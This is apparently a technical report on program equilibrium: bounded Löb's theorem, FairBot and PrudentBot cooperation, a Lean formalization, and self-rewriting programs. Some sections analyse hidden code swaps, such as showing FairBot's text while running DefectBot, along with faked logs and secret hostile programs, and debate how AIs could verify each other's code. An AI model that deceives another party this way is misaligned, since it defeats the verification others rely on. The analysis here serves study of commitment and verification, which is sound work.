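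> **Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula whose only free variable is k, and let f be a computable function such that, for every constant c, f(k) > c log k for all sufficiently large k. Suppose S proves that for all k, □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k). Then there is a number K such that S proves p(k) for all k > K.

The function f sets the budget. For two FairBots, f(k) = k, which grows faster than any multiple of log k. The threshold K depends on S, p and f, and the theorem gives no value for it.

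Löb's original theorem is about one sentence, but here S proves nearly all of a family of sentences, p(0), p(1), p(2) and so on, with a single proof of fixed length. A proof of p(k) for a particular k needs only the extra symbols for writing k into it, and in binary their number grows like log k. A million takes 20 binary digits. In tally marks, it would take a million symbols, and no proof that mentioned k could fit in k symbols.

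Critch needs S to be efficient in four ways, which Duclaux and colleagues list:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- Proofs in S can introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
- If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, then S can prove that it has one, using at most a constant times n symbols.

The last of these is the bounded form of the derivability condition D1. The proof also needs the bounded form of D3, in which S itself proves that this checking is possible.

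### The proof, with lengths attached

The proof follows that of Löb's theorem, but every □ now has a limit on proof length. Besides f, the proof uses a smaller limit g, which must eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k, and f must eventually exceed every constant multiple of g. If f(k) = k, then g(k) = (log k)² works.

The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a variable. It supplies a formula ψ(k) that amounts to "if I have a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". S then proves the following lines, where c₁ to c₅ are constants that do not depend on k:

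1. ψ(k) ↔ (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □[c₁ log k] (ψ(k) → (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k))), because line 1 has one proof for all k.
3. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[g(k) + c₂ log k] (□[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k)), by joining a proof of ψ(k) to the proof in line 2.
4. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[c₃ g(k)] □[g(k)] ψ(k), by checking the proof of ψ(k) inside S.
5. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[c₄ g(k)] p(k), by joining the proofs in lines 3 and 4.
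6. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → □[f(k)] p(k) for all k above some k₁, because f(k) exceeds c₄ g(k) there.
7. □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k), by assumption.
8. □[g(k)] ψ(k) → p(k) for k > k₁, from lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ(k) for k > k₁, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □[c₅ log k] ψ(k) for k > k₁, because lines 1 to 9 make up one proof for all such k.
11. □[g(k)] ψ(k) for all k above some k₂, because g(k) exceeds c₅ log k there.
12. p(k) for all k above both k₁ and k₂, from lines 8 and 11.

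Line 1 uses the assumption that S can express computable functions, since statements in S must refer to g and to S's own proofs. Short numerals matter at lines 2 and 10, where a proof that covers every k becomes a proof about one k. The resources needed to check a proof matter at line 4. Abbreviations help throughout, because long expressions don't have to be written out each time.

Line 10 only needs g(k) to be as large as some multiple of log k, but the multiple required depends on c₅. That constant depends in turn on the length of the proof in lines 1 to 9, which contains the definition of g and therefore the multiple itself. Choosing a g that outgrows every multiple of log k avoids this circularity.

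Suppose checking a proof of n symbols takes e(n) symbols, where e need not be linear. Line 4 then has e(g(k)) in place of c₃ g(k), and f(k) must be larger than e(g(k)). With f(k) = k, any polynomial e works, because a power of log k is eventually smaller than k. If e is exponential, the argument fails, because 2 to the power of log k is already k.

For two copies of FairBotₖ, the theorem's hypothesis follows from the source code. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. By the theorem, p(k) is then true for every k above the threshold, so both programs cooperate. If two programmers write their FairBots separately, p(k) becomes "both cooperate", as in the unbounded proof. Each program then has to derive from p(k) that the other cooperates, so f(k) is k minus a small multiple of log k, which still grows fast enough.

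Above the threshold the pair is a program equilibrium, because FairBotₖ never lets a defector score 3. Below it the pair may not be. Suppose k is large enough for the proof about CooperateBot but too small for the proof about FairBotₖ itself. Two copies of FairBotₖ then defect and get 1 each, while a player who switched to CooperateBot would get 2. (This case is worked out here from the definitions.)

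### A gap in the growth condition

S must prove every line of the proof, including line 6, so it must prove that f(k) exceeds c₄ g(k) for all large k. The growth condition in Critch's theorem, as quoted above, only requires this inequality to be true.

Levine reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model made by OpenAI, found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Levine doesn't spell out the gap, but he writes that users of the theorem must establish an "internal domination", which presumably means an inequality between functions that S can prove. The following counterexample, worked out for this report, shows that the original condition is too weak.

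Let p(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes an S-proof of a contradiction". Define f(k) to be k if p(k) is true, and 0 otherwise. Since S is consistent, f(k) is in fact k for every k, so f satisfies the growth condition.

S can prove □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k) for all k by cases. If p(k) holds, the implication holds. If p(k) fails, then f(k) is 0 by definition. No proof has zero symbols, so □[f(k)] p(k) is false and the implication holds.

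The theorem as quoted would now give a K such that S proves p(k) for all k > K. S would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The argument fails at line 6, because to prove that f(k) eventually exceeds c₄ g(k), S would first have to prove that f(k) never drops to 0, and therefore that S is consistent.

Requiring S to prove the inequality needed at line 6 fixes the argument. When f(k) = k and g(k) = (log k)², PA can prove the inequality with elementary algebra, so two bounded FairBots still cooperate. The correction matters when the theorem is applied to a budget function with a more complicated definition.

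### Opponents with different budgets

The two FairBots so far have had the same budget. When budgets differ, a FairBot can lose cooperation because its opponent's budget is too large, as an example worked out for this report shows. Suppose the first FairBot has a budget of a million and the second has a budget of 2 to the power of a million. In binary, the larger budget is a 1 followed by a million zeros. The sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first" has to contain this number, so it has more than a million symbols, and so does any proof of it. The first FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. The second defects too, because PA is sound and so cannot prove the false statement that the first cooperates.

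Critch avoids the problem by letting a program's budget grow with the length of its opponent's code. Let |X| be the length of program X in symbols and G an increasing function. A family of programs Aₖ, one for each k, is *G-fair* if S proves that for every k and every opponent X,

> □[k + G(|X|)] (X(Aₖ) = C) → Aₖ(X) = C

Aₖ cooperates with X whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols that X cooperates with Aₖ. Critch's cooperation theorem states that if G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair families A and B there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r.

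To see why, let a be the sentence "Aₘ cooperates with Bₙ" and b the sentence "Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ". G-fairness gives two implications:

- □[m + G(|Bₙ|)] b → a
- □[n + G(|Aₘ|)] a → b

Let h be the smaller of the two budgets minus the few symbols needed to derive either a or b alone from a proof of a ∧ b. If a ∧ b has a proof of at most h symbols, both programs cooperate, so S proves □[h] (a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).

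This has the form the bounded theorem requires, except that it has two variables. One can code the pair (m, n) as a single number, which takes about log m + log n symbols to write, so h has to outgrow every multiple of log m + log n. In the budget m + G(|Bₙ|), the term m outgrows every multiple of log m. The code of Bₙ contains n in binary, so |Bₙ| is at least log n, and G(|Bₙ|) outgrows every multiple of log n provided that G outgrows every multiple of its argument. The other budget works the same way. If the work of checking a proof is linear in its length, G(ℓ) = ℓ² grows fast enough, and S can prove that it does. The bounded theorem then gives a ∧ b for all sufficiently large m and n.

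G-fairness requires a program to cooperate in some cases but never requires it to defect, so CooperateBot is G-fair for every G, although anyone can exploit it. A FairBot with budget k + G(|X|) is G-fair and also unexploitable, because it cooperates *only* if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though it can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate.

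### A machine-checked version

Critch assumed that the work S needs to check one of its own proofs grows linearly with the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for a particular S, which is PA with two extra symbols, one for each move. They count a proof's length in symbols and show that the work S needs to check a proof of length n is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This bound is much weaker than Critch's, but the argument applies it only to very short proofs, whose length is some power of log k, so the work stays below k once k is large enough.

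The whole theory is also formalized in Lean, including the bounded theorem and the cooperation of two bounded FairBots. The code has about 159,000 lines, 96,000 of them for the polynomial bound. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and chose the statements to prove. Lean's core program checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proofs, only Lean, the library of mathematical logic that the code builds on, and ten definitions, such as those of proof length and of what it means to run a program.

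S has an axiom stating that one of the two extra symbols denotes 0 and the other denotes 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another correct proof of exactly the same length. The previous section's result, in which FairBot defects against its mirror image CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates, depends on this exchange and holds at *every* budget because the exchange preserves proof length.

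A sentence of arithmetic can refer to a program only through a code number, and exchanging two symbols in the sentence leaves an ordinary numeral unchanged. The sentence would therefore still refer to FairBot when it should refer to CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues solved this by giving each program a name that contains the two symbols, so that exchanging them turns the program's name into the name of its mirror image.

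Duclaux and colleagues conclude from bounded Löb that, for large k, a program called DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. This corrects a published claim by Critch, Dennis and Russell, who described DIMCID and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that *if it cooperates, its opponent defects*. Let d be the sentence "DIMCID defects". A proof of d is almost a proof of that conditional, because d makes the "if" part false. So if d has a short enough proof, DIMCID finds a proof of the conditional and defects. This makes □d → d provable, with suitable budgets, and the bounded theorem then gives d.

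### Proving that a search fails

Bounded Löb produces short proofs that a search succeeds. Short proofs that a search fails are harder to find, as the program AntiBotₖ shows. AntiBotₖ searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBotₖ defects against itself, but S has no proof of this with at most k symbols.

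How much longer such a proof might have to be is a question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". For each n, S can prove Con(n) by checking all texts of up to n symbols, but this proof is exponentially long. The method that gave short proofs of p(k) does not work here, because it would need a single proof that Con(n) holds for all n, which would be a proof in S that S is consistent.

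Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that for some constant ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. Pudlák also showed that Con(n) has a proof of length polynomial in n, so the exponential search is unnecessary. According to Duclaux and colleagues, it is still unknown whether Con(n) has a proof of only about n symbols.

Some matches depend on whether a proof of at most k symbols can show that another k-symbol proof search fails. Duclaux and colleagues define a program, CupodTrollBotₖ, that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's source code is CupodBotₖ's. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against FairBotₖ the search fails, so CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates. FairBotₖ cooperates only if it can prove this within k symbols, which requires proving that CupodTrollBotₖ's search fails. If such a proof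 exists, both programs cooperate. If not, FairBotₖ defects while CupodTrollBotₖ cooperates, and FairBotₖ gets 3. Duclaux and colleagues list the match as open, but they show that a proof short enough for FairBotₖ would also yield a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols, with n only slightly smaller than k.

PrudentBot is a more important case, because the unbounded theory gave it such a good record. Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a bounded version exists. The version that Duclaux and colleagues study cooperates if it finds two proofs in S, each of at most k symbols: one that its opponent cooperates with it, and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For large k its matches come out as follows, with PrudentBot's move first:

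| PrudentBotₖ against | If short proofs of failure exist | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| FairBotₖ | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBotₖ | C, C | D, D |

FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, and PrudentBotₖ has to prove, within its own budget, that the search fails. So nobody knows whether PrudentBotₖ cooperates with FairBot, or even with copies of itself.

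The unbounded PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty by using PA+1 to check how its opponent treats DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues point out that in their setting, where every program searches in the same system, a designer can increase only the budget. But a designer could also let the bounded PrudentBot run this check in PA+1, and by this report's own argument, that is enough. As in the unbounded case, PA+1 proves that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating, and therefore that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot. The same proof works for every k, so its length grows only with the number of digits in k, or a small power of that number.

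For large k, then, FairBotₖ passes the check, and PA can prove that it does. PrudentBotₖ's move therefore depends only on whether it can prove that FairBotₖ cooperates, as a FairBot's would, so the two cooperate by the bounded theorem. The same reasoning applies when PrudentBotₖ plays a copy of itself.

### How large the budget must be

Neither Critch's theorem nor the Lean version gives a number for the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues prove some steps by showing that a statement holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees that a proof of the statement exists, but gives no bound on its length.

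The known bounds are also too loose for a useful estimate. Suppose, very generously, that every constant in the argument is 1, that the proof of ψ(k) takes only log k symbols, and that checking a proof of n symbols takes n¹⁶ steps. The argument then works only if (log k)¹⁶ stays below k, which requires k to exceed about 2¹⁰⁸, a number with 33 digits. This calculation, made here for illustration, applies to one way of proving cooperation. The programs might start to cooperate at a far smaller budget, though not before k exceeds the length of the sentence they have to prove.

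Levine poses the size of the threshold as an open problem for mathematicians. Suppose S proves □P → P in k symbols. Löb's theorem guarantees that S also proves P, and Levine asks how long the shortest proof can be, in symbols, as a function of k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the Löbian argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first application, he proposes choosing a specific proof system, proving within it the inequality that the corrected theorem needs, and calculating a budget above which two FairBots cooperate.

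He also suggests an experiment that needs no new theory. One could write a bounded proof search for a weak system, give it two explicit programs, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this with progressively longer programs would indicate whether the threshold grows polynomially with code length. This growth rate would determine how much a self-rewriting program could lengthen its code before its opponent's budget was too small to find the proof.

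## When the rewrite happens and whether the other program sees it

A rewritten program can strain its opponent's proof-search budget only if the opponent reads the new code. If the opponent read the old code, its proof is about a program that is no longer running. The effect of a rewrite on cooperation therefore depends on when it happens and whether the original code showed that it would happen.

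A program *replaces itself* when it puts the text of another program, its successor, in its own place. The successor receives the opponent's text and makes any move that is still to come, and the old program takes no further part. An opponent might look several times, so "reading" here means its last look before it settles on its own move. There are four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Text the opponent reads | Program that moves |
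|---|---|---|
| **Early**: before the reading | the successor | the successor |
| **Built-in**: after the reading, by a rule in the code | the original, with its rule | whichever successor the rule installs |
| **Hidden**: after the reading, with no sign in the code | the original | the successor |
| **Late**: after the move | the original | the original |

The simplest case is a rewrite that happens before the opponent reads the program. The opponent then reads and plays against the successor, as if the player had submitted it originally. If a FairBot turns into DefectBot before another FairBot reads it, the other FairBot defects too, and both get 1. Whether cooperation survives a visible rewrite depends on the successor's code, which the next section covers.

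Replacing a program after both players have moved doesn't change the payoffs in a one-shot game, because they depend only on the two moves. Two FairBots that cooperate and then turn into DefectBots still get 2 each.

The exception is a move that only promises a later action. Tennenholtz's two programmers decide whether to open disk space to each other. If cooperating means opening the space now, for good, a later change of program can't undo it. If it means agreeing to open the space next month, the program that runs next month decides whether to open it. Any replacement in the meantime comes before the move that determines the payoffs, so it counts as built-in or hidden. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In the discussion under Vladimir Slepnev's *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), a reader recalls Jim Fearon's conclusion that commitment problems and private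 information are almost the only explanations for why rationally led states fight when they could strike a bargain.

### A self-rewriting program is still a program

When a program's replacement is built in, an opponent that reads the original has still read the right program. Suppose that p, after reading q, outputs either a move or the text of a successor. The successor then runs on q and may output a successor of its own. If this chain ends, it ends in a move determined by p and q, and that move is p(q) in the definition of a program game. The chain could also go on forever without producing a move, so the game has to exclude such programs along with all others that never halt.

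The opponent's proof must therefore also cover the rewriting. To prove that p cooperates, FairBot must prove which successor p installs against it and that this successor cooperates. If p always installs the same program, a short calculation shows which one. If p chooses its successor by searching for proofs, the opponent may be unable to prove what p will choose, for reasons a later section explains.

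Any other input that affects the choice of successor matters too. Suppose that p cooperates unless its owner sends a password before the move, in which case it installs DefectBot. FairBot can read this rule but not a message that hasn't arrived, so it can't prove that p will cooperate. It therefore defects, even if the owner never sends the password.

The successor also has to keep track of which text the opponent read. In an example worked out for this report, p installs an ordinary FairBot against everyone, and X cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. The installed FairBot proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates. But X read p, so X defects, and p's owner gets 0. FairBot is unexploitable when opponents read FairBot's own text. To protect p, its successor would have to look for a proof that X cooperates with *p*.

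### Hidden replacement

A player in Tennenholtz's game can't secretly replace their program, because the same computer shows the file to the other program and runs it. Secret replacement becomes possible if the players run their programs on their own machines and send each other the text. One player can then send the text of FairBot but run DefectBot. The other player's FairBot proves that the program it has read will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 3. The proof is correct, and because PA is sound, the program that was sent would cooperate, but the proof doesn't apply to the DefectBot that the player ran.

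A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows that no cleverer program could fix this. In their setting, a program receives, in place of its opponent's text, a *signal*, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might be. Player 1's program receives the signal s₁(q) when player 2 submits q, and player 2's program receives s₂(p) when player 1 submits p. If every signal identifies the opponent correctly and with certainty, the game is the ordinary program game. If every program produces the same signal, reading it is useless, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move.

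Player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p, every signal m that player 1's program might receive, and every move x, there is a program p′ such that

- s₂(p′) = s₂(p), so player 2's program cannot tell p′ from p, and
- p′(m) = x, so p′ makes the move x when it receives m.

The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged.

> **Theorem.** If both players have undetectable deviations, then the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

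The proof is short. Let (p, q) be a program equilibrium in which player 1 moves a and player 2 moves b.

1. Let x be a move that gives player 1 the highest payoff available against b.
2. Some program p′ gives off the same signal as p and plays x on the signal s₁(q).
3. Player 2's program receives the same signal as before, so it still plays b.
4. By switching to p′, player 1 would therefore get the payoff of x against b.
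5. In an equilibrium this switch brings no gain, so a is already a best reply to b.
6. The same argument for player 2 shows that b is a best reply to a, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, for any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, each player can submit a program that always plays their equilibrium move. Neither program responds to anything, so a player who deviates can change only their own move, which doesn't improve their payoff.

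This report applies the theorem to hidden replacement by treating each player's submission as a pair, a text to show and a program to run. The signal depends only on the text. For any pair and any move x, the player can keep the text and run a program that always plays x. This satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, so mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each, is the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. Choosing programs at random doesn't help, because a player could keep each text in the mixture and run DefectBot behind all of them.

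The theorem doesn't undermine cooperation under full transparency. The definition requires every group of programs that look alike to the opponent to contain at least one program for each possible move, which means at least two programs in the prisoner's dilemma. When the opponent sees exactly which program it faces, each group has only one member, so the requirement isn't met.

Testing a program without reading its code allows a swap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs learns nothing about its behaviour on other inputs. Tests can deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real match.

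### When only one player can swap unseen

Suppose that player 1 can swap programs unseen and player 2 cannot. Steps 1 to 5 of the proof use only player 1's undetectable deviations, so in any equilibrium player 1's move must still be a best reply to player 2's. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means player 1 defects. The theorem doesn't force player 2 to defect, but player 2 would get 0 by cooperating and can always get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot. So mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome, even though only one player can swap unseen.

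Being able to swap programs unseen therefore leaves player 1 with 1 point, when it could have had 2 with both programs in full view. A player in this position would give up as much as one point to lose that ability, provided the other player could see that it was gone.

Other games are more forgiving. In an example worked out here, a buyer decides whether to pay and a seller decides whether to deliver. The buyer's payoff comes first:

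| | Seller delivers | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Buyer refuses** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without programs, the seller always does better by cheating, so the buyer refuses and both get 1. If the buyer can read the seller's code, both can get 2, even if the seller learns nothing reliable about the buyer's. The seller submits a program that always delivers, and the buyer submits one that pays if it reads exactly that program and otherwise refuses. The buyer could swap programs unseen but has no reason to, since paying is the best reply to delivery. The seller would like to cheat, but the buyer would refuse after any change to the seller's code, leaving the seller with at most 1. The code of any player tempted to cheat therefore has to be visible, which in the prisoner's dilemma means both players' code.

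### Partial views

The opponent may also notice a swap only some of the time. Suppose that it notices with probability d before moving, and then defects. The swapping player expects 3(1 − d) + d, or 3 − 2d, compared with 2 for leaving the program alone. Swapping has no advantage once d reaches one half, so with these payoffs even an inspection that catches only half of all swaps would remove the incentive.

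Duclaux and colleagues tested a different kind of imperfect view. They used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and a bounded FairBot, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program receives a blurred signal that gives the most weight to its actual opponent and less weight to other programs the more they differ from it. A transparency level between 0 and 1 measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the signal removes. A caution parameter sets how sure a program must be before it cooperates. At caution 0.8, it cooperates if the signal puts at least 80% of the probability on opponents with which it would cooperate. At that setting, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47, and full cooperation first appeared at 0.48. At caution 1, full cooperation required full transparency. These results compare programs by their behaviour.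 When the experimenters compared source code instead, the thresholds were 0.57 at caution 0.8 and 1 at caution 1. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every transparency level, but in simulations where successful programs become more common, every population ended up cooperating once the threshold was reached.

All these thresholds assume that programs have no short proofs that a proof search fails. Whether such proofs exist is the open question from the previous section. If they do, the more cautious programs also switch between cooperating and not cooperating as transparency varies at low levels, so there is no single threshold.

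The thresholds also measure only how clear a signal has to be for programs that follow the caution rule, not how much information a program needs to identify its opponent. Each program receives the whole probability distribution, and the eight programs all produce different distributions unless transparency is 0. Even at transparency 0.01, a program with a table of the eight distributions could identify its opponent exactly. The experiment also doesn't let any player show one program and run another, so the theorem still applies to a player who can do that, however clear the signal is.

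### Making the code that was read the code that runs

Cooperation now depends on whether a player can show that the source code it displays is the program it will run. A reader of *Self-modification as a game theory problem* doubts that it can. "Any source code could be faked", he writes. He thinks that proving anything to each other gets harder as the two parties become more capable, and he expects them to end up at war.

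Slepnev replies that war wastes resources, so sufficiently rational parties will find some way to secure their common interest. This shows that both would gain from a reliable method, but not that one exists. Mutual defection is wasteful too, and it is still the only equilibrium when both players can swap programs unseen. Another reader similarly objects that Slepnev might as well say that rational players who can talk never defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Slepnev more or less accepts the comparison, but counts the ability to make binding commitments as part of being sufficiently rational, which assumes what is in dispute.

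More practical suggestions come from an online discussion, *How could AIs see each other's source code*. Max H points out that the code a machine is running is a fact about the world that can be observed. An inspector could copy the machine's memory, reconstruct the program from the copy and prove things about that program. PaulK proposes that each party keep detailed logs, which the other can check against the published code and against what the machine visibly does. PaulK also names the proposal's main weakness, which is that the logs can show that a certain program is running but not that it is the only one. A machine could keep perfect logs of a FairBot while a DefectBot running beside it sends the move.

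PaulK suggests closing this gap by using up the spare capacity. If the machine can do A units of computation and the published program needs B, the inspector demands A − B units of work that is hard to do and easy to check. But the inspector has to know both numbers. A critic in the same discussion replies that a party with a faster algorithm, or some trick in its hardware, would need less than B and could use the difference for something else.

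One of Slepnev's readers points out that nobody can fake the code of a program that you build yourself, since you watch every part go in. Slepnev's proposal extends this advantage to both parties. They would

1. bargain over the design of a single joint successor,
2. build it in a place that both can monitor,
3. gradually transfer all their resources to it, and
4. shut down the originals.

In the game version of this arrangement, each player sends a text to a trusted workshop, which builds one machine for each different text it receives. Each player may then hand over their move to a machine. Suppose both send the same text, describing a machine that cooperates for both players if both have handed over their moves, and otherwise defects for whoever has. If both hand over, each gets 2. This is the same equilibrium as CliqueBot's, since a player who sends a different text or keeps their own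 move faces a defecting machine. The players no longer need to trust each other's displayed code, but they must trust the workshop and actually give up control of their moves.

Contributors to *How could AIs see each other's source code* disagree about how much this achieves. The proposal's defender argues that inspecting a rival's own machine, where the rival controls everything and has every reason to deceive, is much harder than watching a construction site that neither side controls. His critic thinks the proposal only moves the original problem, because one party could secretly build a second, hostile program or fail to shut down when the time comes.

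The order of Slepnev's steps removes much of the worry that an original will refuse to shut down. If the parties take turns transferring one hundredth of their resources, neither is ever more than a hundredth ahead, and an original that refuses to shut down at the end has no resources left to fight with. The secret program is harder to rule out, because it could run on resources that its owner never declared, and watching the construction site would not reveal them. Like PaulK's inspector, each party would need to know everything the other has.

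## Which visible replacements keep the cooperation

When a FairBot rewrites itself early, its opponent reads the new program's text, so whether cooperation survives depends on what the opponent can prove about that program.

FairBot and PrudentBot respond only to provable behaviour, so a successor can have different comments, variable names or even a different programming language. But opponents must still be able to prove that the successor cooperates, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. If a FairBot replaces itself with a network trained to make the same moves, the network cooperates with another FairBot. That FairBot finds no proof of this and defects, so the network gets 0, whereas DefectBot would have got 1.

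### The condition for facing a FairBot

Let R be the successor and F the FairBot it faces. Let a be the sentence "R cooperates with F" and b the sentence "F cooperates with R". The definitions give an exact condition, worked out here. F cooperates with R if and only if

> PA proves □b → a.

In other words, PA must be able to prove that R cooperates if a proof of F's cooperation exists.

This condition is sufficient because F's own code gives □a → b. Together with □b → a, this forms the same circle as in a match between two FairBots, and Löb's theorem gives a ∧ b. The condition is also necessary, because if F cooperates, then PA proves a and therefore also proves □b → a.

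The condition also allows R to cooperate in other cases, which is why FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. It restricts only how R treats F.

PA has to *prove* the implication □b → a, which is not guaranteed even when the implication is true. For example, F defects against DefectBot, so b is false, and PA can't prove b because PA is sound. This makes □b false and □b → a true. But PA can't prove the implication in this case, because it would have to prove that b has no proof, which would amount to proving its own consistency.

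If the opponent is a PrudentBot, the same condition applies with PrudentBot in F's place, and PA+1 must also prove that R defects against DefectBot. If the opponent is a CliqueBot, R's source code must match CliqueBot's exactly.

### Five successors and three opponents

The table gives the successor's payoff first and assumes unlimited proof searches.

| Successor | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | against CliqueBot |
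|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **DefectBot** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The 2, 2 in the last column requires an exact copy, so any rewrite at all ends cooperation with a CliqueBot.

The entry for CooperateBot against PrudentBot is surprising because the player's payoff drops from 2 to 0 when its program becomes more cooperative. PrudentBot proves that CooperateBot cooperates with it, but defects because it can't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot.

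A player could make this mistake while simplifying its program. Suppose a FairBot reads its opponent first and proves that the opponent will cooperate. The proof search is finished, so an automatic optimiser might reduce the whole program to the single instruction "cooperate". If the opponent then reads the shortened program, a FairBot will still cooperate, but a PrudentBot will defect. The original proof doesn't rule this out, because it was about the opponent's response to the old program.

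A small addition would have satisfied PrudentBot. One possible successor, devised here as an example, defects if its opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and cooperates with everyone else. PrudentBot can prove that this successor cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates. But if DefectBot's text has one added comment, the successor cooperates with it and gets 0 while DefectBot gets 3. PrudentBot checks how a program treats one particular defector, and a program can pass that check while still cooperating with all the others.

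### Why identical moves are the wrong goal

For a FairBot, requiring the successor to provably make the same move as the original against every opponent would allow a dangerous successor and rule out a safe one. A cautious designer might impose this requirement because every modal agent would then treat the original and the successor alike.

Barasz and colleagues define a program called JustBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. A FairBot that rewrote its code but kept proving things about a fixed copy of its old text would become JustBot. JustBot makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent, and no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can. If X is such a program, JustBot cooperates because it proves that X cooperates with FairBot, but X defects because JustBot's text is different,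 and JustBot gets 0.

A FairBot translated into another language, with its self-reference updated to the new text, finds no proof that X cooperates with it, so it defects and gets 1. The original FairBot cooperated with X, so the translation fails the test of identical moves, even though it is the successor that a careful designer would want. It follows the same rule as FairBot but makes a different move because X treats the new text differently.

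The proof has to be about the text that the opponent reads, which is the new text when the replacement is visible and the old text when it is built in.

### Changing the theory

A successor may also search for proofs in a different theory. Barasz and colleagues state a condition under which two FairBots with different theories still cooperate. There must be a theory S, not necessarily the theory of either program, such that

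- Löb's theorem holds for S,
- each FairBot's theory proves everything that S proves, and
- S can prove that this is so.

Their example pairs a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom □⊥ with one that uses PA+1, whose extra axiom is ¬□⊥. The two theories contradict each other, but both contain PA, so PA can serve as S. Write □₁ for provability in the first FairBot's theory and □₂ for provability in the second's, and let A and B state that the first and second FairBots cooperate. PA then proves these lines, filled in here:

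1. □₁B → A and □₂A → B, from the two programs' code.
2. □B → □₁B and □A → □₂A, because both theories extend PA.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

This proof uses neither of the disputed axioms, so both FairBots find it and cooperate. Cooperation with a FairBot therefore survives any change of theory that keeps PA as a provable common part. But the successor may no longer be safe. In an earlier example, a FairBot that uses PA plus □⊥ cooperates with a program that defects unless it finds a contradiction in PA.

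PrudentBot responds to such changes in an unexpected way, which the following two cases, worked out here, illustrate.

Suppose first that a FairBot upgrades from PA to PA+1, which is stronger and still sound. The upgraded FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in PA+1 that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which takes PA+2. PrudentBot uses only PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so the check fails. PrudentBot and the upgraded FairBot then defect against each other, and each scores one point less than before the upgrade.

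Suppose instead that the FairBot switches to PA plus □⊥. PA+1 can prove that *this* theory is consistent, by the argument given when the theory was introduced, so it can also prove that the new program defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with the new program, and both players get 2.

So PrudentBot rejects the successor with the true axiom and accepts the one with the false axiom, because its check depends on whether PA+1 can prove the successor's theory consistent, which has little to do with whether the theory is sound. A PrudentBot that checked with PA+2 would accept both.

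### Replacing proof with simulation

A FairBot could also stop searching for proofs and run its opponent instead, with the random cut-off mentioned earlier to prevent an endless regress. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes such a program, the *ε-grounded FairBot*, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies the move its opponent makes against it. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move.

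When two of these programs meet, the chance that the first n nested runs all fail to stop is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the match ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, the chance of going beyond 500 runs is less than 1%. The innermost run cooperates and the others copy it, so both programs cooperate every time, however small ε is.

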